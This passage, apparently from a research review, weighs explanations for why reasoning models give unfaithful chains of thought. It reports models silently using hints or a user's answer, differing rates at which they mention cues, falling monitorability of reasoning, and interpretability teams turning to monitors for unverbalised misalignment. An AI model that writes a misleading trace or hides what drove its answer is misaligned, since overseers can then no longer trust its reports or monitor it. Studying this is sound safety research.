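The accumulated-bias account doesn't explain the cosine case, in which Haiku took a number from the user's answer in a single step, or the traces Feng and colleagues observed that support one option and then abruptly switch to the hinted one. For Qwen-3-32B, traces written under a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely, the opposite of what accumulated bias predicts. Bias also has less chance to build up in mathematics, where a small reasoning model usually recovered from a false sentence inserted into its trace. Even where nudging occurs, the account doesn't explain why the model never mentions the cue.

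The third candidate is difficulty. On easy questions, the model has its answer early and most of the text plays no part in reaching it, whereas on hard ones it has to work the answer out in writing. This has a mathematical basis in the transformer's fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive operations it can perform before it writes a token. Pan and colleagues review proofs that such a model can't solve some problems whose required steps grow with input size unless it writes intermediate tokens and reads them back.

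An account based on task difficulty fits the contrast between R1's traces on MMLU and on GPQA-Diamond. It also fits the finding that Gemma and Llama followed corrupted steps more often on tasks that were harder for them. But Chen and colleagues found that models seemed to mention hints less often on harder questions. The account can explain this if it measures the difficulty of the easiest available route to an answer, not of the question itself. A plain hint makes a hard question easy because the model can copy the answer. Using a hint that requires modular arithmetic is still hard, and models rarely used such hints without mentioning them.

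Even this version has gaps. A model may use written steps that it doesn't need. GPT-OSS 20B can solve many three-digit addition problems without written reasoning, yet the frozen-attention result suggests that it ordinarily relies on its written partial sums. A model may also need to write without needing the text to be meaningful. In experiments that Pan and colleagues review, models solved some reasoning tasks while writing only dots, and one study recovered the missing steps from the activations. Most importantly, difficulty does not determine what a model writes when it doesn't need the text. Grading hints and professors' opinions are equally easy to copy, but models mention them at very different rates.

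### One mechanism or several

Each account explains a different part of the evidence, so perhaps there is no single mechanism to find. The cases traced in most detail support this view. Haiku derived a cosine from the user's answer, Opus 4.6 repeated an answer that a wrong label had probably taught it, and the name on a résumé changed how often certain considerations appeared. All three can produce a misleading trace, but they have little else in common. Zaman and Srivastava found that even the same hint can affect the answer mainly through the written reasoning in one model and mainly bypass it in another.

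A chain of thought can be unfaithful to the model's computation in many ways, so a single internal cause would be surprising. But an account that accepts several mechanisms can become too easy to defend, since anyone can explain an awkward result by adding another mechanism. Such an account is informative only if it predicts which mechanism will operate on a given prompt before anyone examines the trace.

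A general account could still describe what determines the route a model takes to its answer. The choice plausibly depends on how difficult the easiest route is and how strong the model's prior belief is. It probably also depends on what draws attention to a hint, which attribution graphs mostly leave unexplained. The account would need a second rule for disclosure, because models can follow hints equally often but mention them at different rates. The evidence fits this kind of account better than it fits any single mechanism, but nobody has yet stated such an account precisely enough to test.

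### A change of priorities at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the attribution graphs, is no longer mainly trying to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a substantial shift over the past year towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction. The team's current work includes monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

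Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and time pressure is another reason there is no general account. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, an account based on traces from 2025 could be out of date before anyone completes it.

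Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). It had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI go well. Two of the groups with full access to frontier models are now less likely to spend years tracing long reasoning step by step. Neither decision shows that a general account is impossible, since a team can set aside a slow project because something else has become more pressing.

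The new priorities may still produce some of the missing evidence. Lindsey notes that investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its context drove the decision. Hint tests address the same questions, but these investigations would address them in strong models doing long tasks. If investigators intervene on the causes they propose, their cases could fill the largest gap in the table. But the cases would come from behaviour that had already attracted attention, so they would reveal little about how often ordinary traces are unfaithful.

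Progress in monitoring also need not lead to better explanations. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Such a monitor can be useful if it flags a suspicious thought for someone to investigate, even if it can't determine whether that thought produced the answer. The same kind of tool failed to help Karvonen and colleagues' agents determine this.
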